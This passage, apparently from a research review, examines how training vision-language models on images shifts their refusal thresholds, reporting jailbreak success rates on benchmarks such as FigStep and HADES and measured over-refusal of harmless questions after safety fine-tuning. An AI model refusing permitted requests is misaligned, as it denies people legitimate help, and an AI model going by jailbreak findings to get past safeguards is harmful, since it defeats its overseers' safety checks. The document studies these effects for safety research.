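| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | −0.93 | −1.45 | +0.52 |

Zong and colleagues trained both LLaVA versions. For Clean, they removed the 247 examples that Llama Guard flagged as harmful in LLaVA's training data, then retrained the model. For Mixed, they added about 3,000 safety examples from VLGuard, each with a picture, to the usual training data.

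The added data made the model stricter by 0.90 on the threshold scale with text alone. With a blank picture, the two versions differed by 2.23. Training on safety examples with pictures therefore affected requests with a picture much more than requests without one, and it reversed the direction of the picture's effect.

The two Qwen editions behaved almost identically on text, but with a blank picture, the Instruct edition refused nearly three times as many harmless requests as the Thinking edition.

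The cause of this difference is less clear, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues do not describe how the two editions' training differed, and the Thinking edition also reasons before it answers. Reasoning can change the picture's effect even when the weights stay the same. Turning it on reversed the shift in InternVL3.5-8B and made GLM-4.6V-Flash much looser. None of the five models with a switchable reasoning mode changed by as much as the 1.06 that separates the Qwen editions, so training probably contributed. But its effect differed between families, since the blank picture made both the Thinking and the Instruct editions of Kimi-VL stricter.

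These pairs rule out architecture alone as what determines whether an image makes a model stricter or looser. Fusion still matters, because an image can affect refusal only if the model can combine it with the text, and the design of fusion could influence how large the effect is. Two models with the same architecture could also learn to combine image and text at different layers. Running the layer-masking test on the Clean and Mixed versions would show whether these two did. Each version comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between them may be due to chance.

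### How training on images weakens refusal of text

Text-only requests involve no fusion, so if a vision-language model refuses fewer of them than its original language model did, training must be responsible.

Zong and colleagues found such a loss on XSTest, a set of dangerous questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of the dangerous questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which started from it, answered 26.5%. Removing the flagged examples from the training data lowered this only to 22.5%. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless questions, 91.2% compared with Vicuna's 74.0%, so training on images had made the model more willing to answer in general. By the signal detection formulas, its threshold for refusing rose by about 0.70, while its ability to distinguish the two kinds of question hardly changed ($d'$ went from 1.95 to 1.98).

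*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found a larger loss even after unsafe text and pictures were filtered out of the training data. The study started from Llama 2 Chat 7B, which has strong safety training, and Tulu 2 7B, which has the same architecture. The last column shows how often the models refused XSTest's harmless questions.

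| Model and training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless text refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, before training on images | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| After training on images | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Images and VLGuard together | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Images first, then VLGuard | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu 2, after training on images | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Same, then safety preferences for text | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
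| Same, then safety preferences for images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Some models lose less of their tendency to refuse. Xu and colleagues found that their vision-language models refused harmful captions about as often as the language models inside them did.

### What safety training with images repairs, and what it costs

The table also suggests that a model tends to refuse mainly on the kind of input on which it learnt to refuse. When VLGuard was part of the main training, almost all image attacks failed, but most text attacks still worked. Training Tulu 2 on text preferences made it safer with text but hardly any safer with images. However, image preferences also made Tulu 2 safer with text, and a separate round of VLGuard training protected Llama 2 against both text and image attacks.

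After that separate round, Llama 2 refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, and its average score on three tests of picture understanding fell from 64.3% to 42.3%. Most of that fall came from one test, where its score dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%.

Ding and colleagues studied the same trade-off in newer models. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard cut its attack success rate on FigStep from 58.5% to zero. Fine-tuning on text alone cut it to 18.8%, so some refusal carried over from text to typographic images. But fine-tuning on VLGuard also lowered the model's score on a test with several pictures per question from 62.9% to 45.8%, while text-only training left that score almost unchanged.

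Because most of the failed answers began with "I'm sorry", Ding and colleagues rewrote VLGuard's stock refusals so that each one explained the danger before giving a safe response. The paired safe and dangerous scenes of MSSBench show what changed in Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Training | Dangerous scenes handled safely | Safe scenes answered helpfully | Separation, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 99.2% | 0.78 |
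| VLGuard, stock refusals | 62.1% | 64.4% | 0.68 |
| VLGuard, explained refusals | 23.0% | 91.2% | 0.61 |

The separation in the last column is calculated from the other two columns, counting an unhelpful answer to a safe scene as a false alarm. Training on stock refusals made the model far more cautious and training on explained refusals made it somewhat more cautious, but neither improved the separation, so neither seems to have made the model better at telling the scenes apart. The figure for the untrained model is imprecise because that model gave so few cautious answers.

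Better training data may avoid some of the loss in general ability that safety training can cause. Ding and colleagues also trained InternVL2.5-8B on 4,000 examples in which the danger often comes from two pictures together and the answers explain that danger. Attacks succeeded less often on several safety tests, and average accuracy on five general tests rose by 0.83%.

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on VLGuard, including the Mixed version of LLaVA, relied partly on superficial features of a question's wording. Small rewordings could therefore remove a refusal or cause an unnecessary one.

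The presence of a picture could be another superficial feature of this kind. In LLaVA's ordinary training data, pictures almost always come with helpful answers, so a model could learn to treat a picture as a reason to answer. VLGuard adds thousands of examples in which a picture comes with a refusal, which could teach the opposite. This would explain why a blank picture makes the Clean version refuse less and the Mixed version refuse more. It also fits Ding and colleagues' finding that models trained on VLGuard refused harmless instructions more often with a white picture than without one. Researchers could test the idea by adding the same requests and refusals to two models' training data, with pictures for one model and as text only for the other.

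### The gap between image and text representations

A third possible explanation is the modality gap: in many models, image tokens occupy a different region of the hidden-state space from text tokens. The gap depends on how training connects the encoder to the language model, so it can vary even between models with the same architecture.

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) measured the modality gap in five models as the statistical distance between image and text tokens, summed over all layers. Models with a larger gap tended to give more unsafe answers to HADES requests, with a correlation of 0.71. With five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance almost one time in five. The models also differed in ways other than the gap.

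Their experiment is better evidence, because it changed the gap while keeping the architecture the same. When they trained the projector, they added a penalty for the average squared distance between the $m$ image tokens $v_a$ and the $n$ text tokens $t_b$ of each example:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \frac{\alpha}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting captions, and $\alpha$ keeps the penalty from dominating it. The training used no safety data. In a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the penalty lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8%. The underlying language model gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the requests when they were given as text, so the penalty closed only about 15% of the difference. The rest may come from other effects of training or from the part of the gap that the penalty did not remove.

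The benefit also depended on the type of request. On HADES with related photographs, where the harm appears in the text, the unsafe rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, where the harm appears only in the image, the rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. This pattern doesn't hold in every model, since ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate on FigStep fell from 46.9% to 35.1%.

Papers on more recent training methods report much larger gains. *MMAligner* (2026), which trains a model to recalibrate its internal representations, reached an average refusal rate of 98.54% on three kinds of jailbreak from JailBreakV. Training only the projector gave a rate of 71%. All of these inputs were attacks, so the rates do not show how much of the gain came from the model refusing all requests more often, including harmless ones.

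### The experiment that is missing

To separate fusion from training, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other fixed. The simplest version has four models, all built from the same language model and trained on the same ordinary picture data. Two would place image tokens in the text sequence and two would use cross-attention. One of each pair would also receive safety examples with pictures. The two LLaVA versions come close to filling half of this design:

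| Shift caused by a blank picture | No added safety data | Safety data with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens in the text sequence | −0.85 | +0.48 |
| Cross-attention | Unknown | Unknown |

If the cross-attention models gave similar values, training would explain most of the difference. If both became stricter, or neither shifted, the design of fusion would matter too.

*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a comparison is feasible. It trains models of both designs from the same small language model on the same data, and the two differ by only a few percent on most benchmarks. The benchmarks cover documents, charts, text recognition and general questions about pictures, but not safety.

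They also added cross-attention layers to Qwen2.5-VL-3B while keeping its existing language weights frozen. The new layers have no effect without an image, so the model should refuse text-only requests exactly as it did before. Any change in refusal when an image is present would then come from the new image pathway and its training, not from a general loss of text safety.

Böhle and colleagues also built versions that differ from plain cross-attention in one respect, such as whether the network updates the image tokens as they pass through it. If the two designs affect refusal differently, these versions could help show which part of the design is responsible. Researchers would need to start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests, train each version several times, and test each on harmful and harmless requests with no picture, a blank picture and a related picture.
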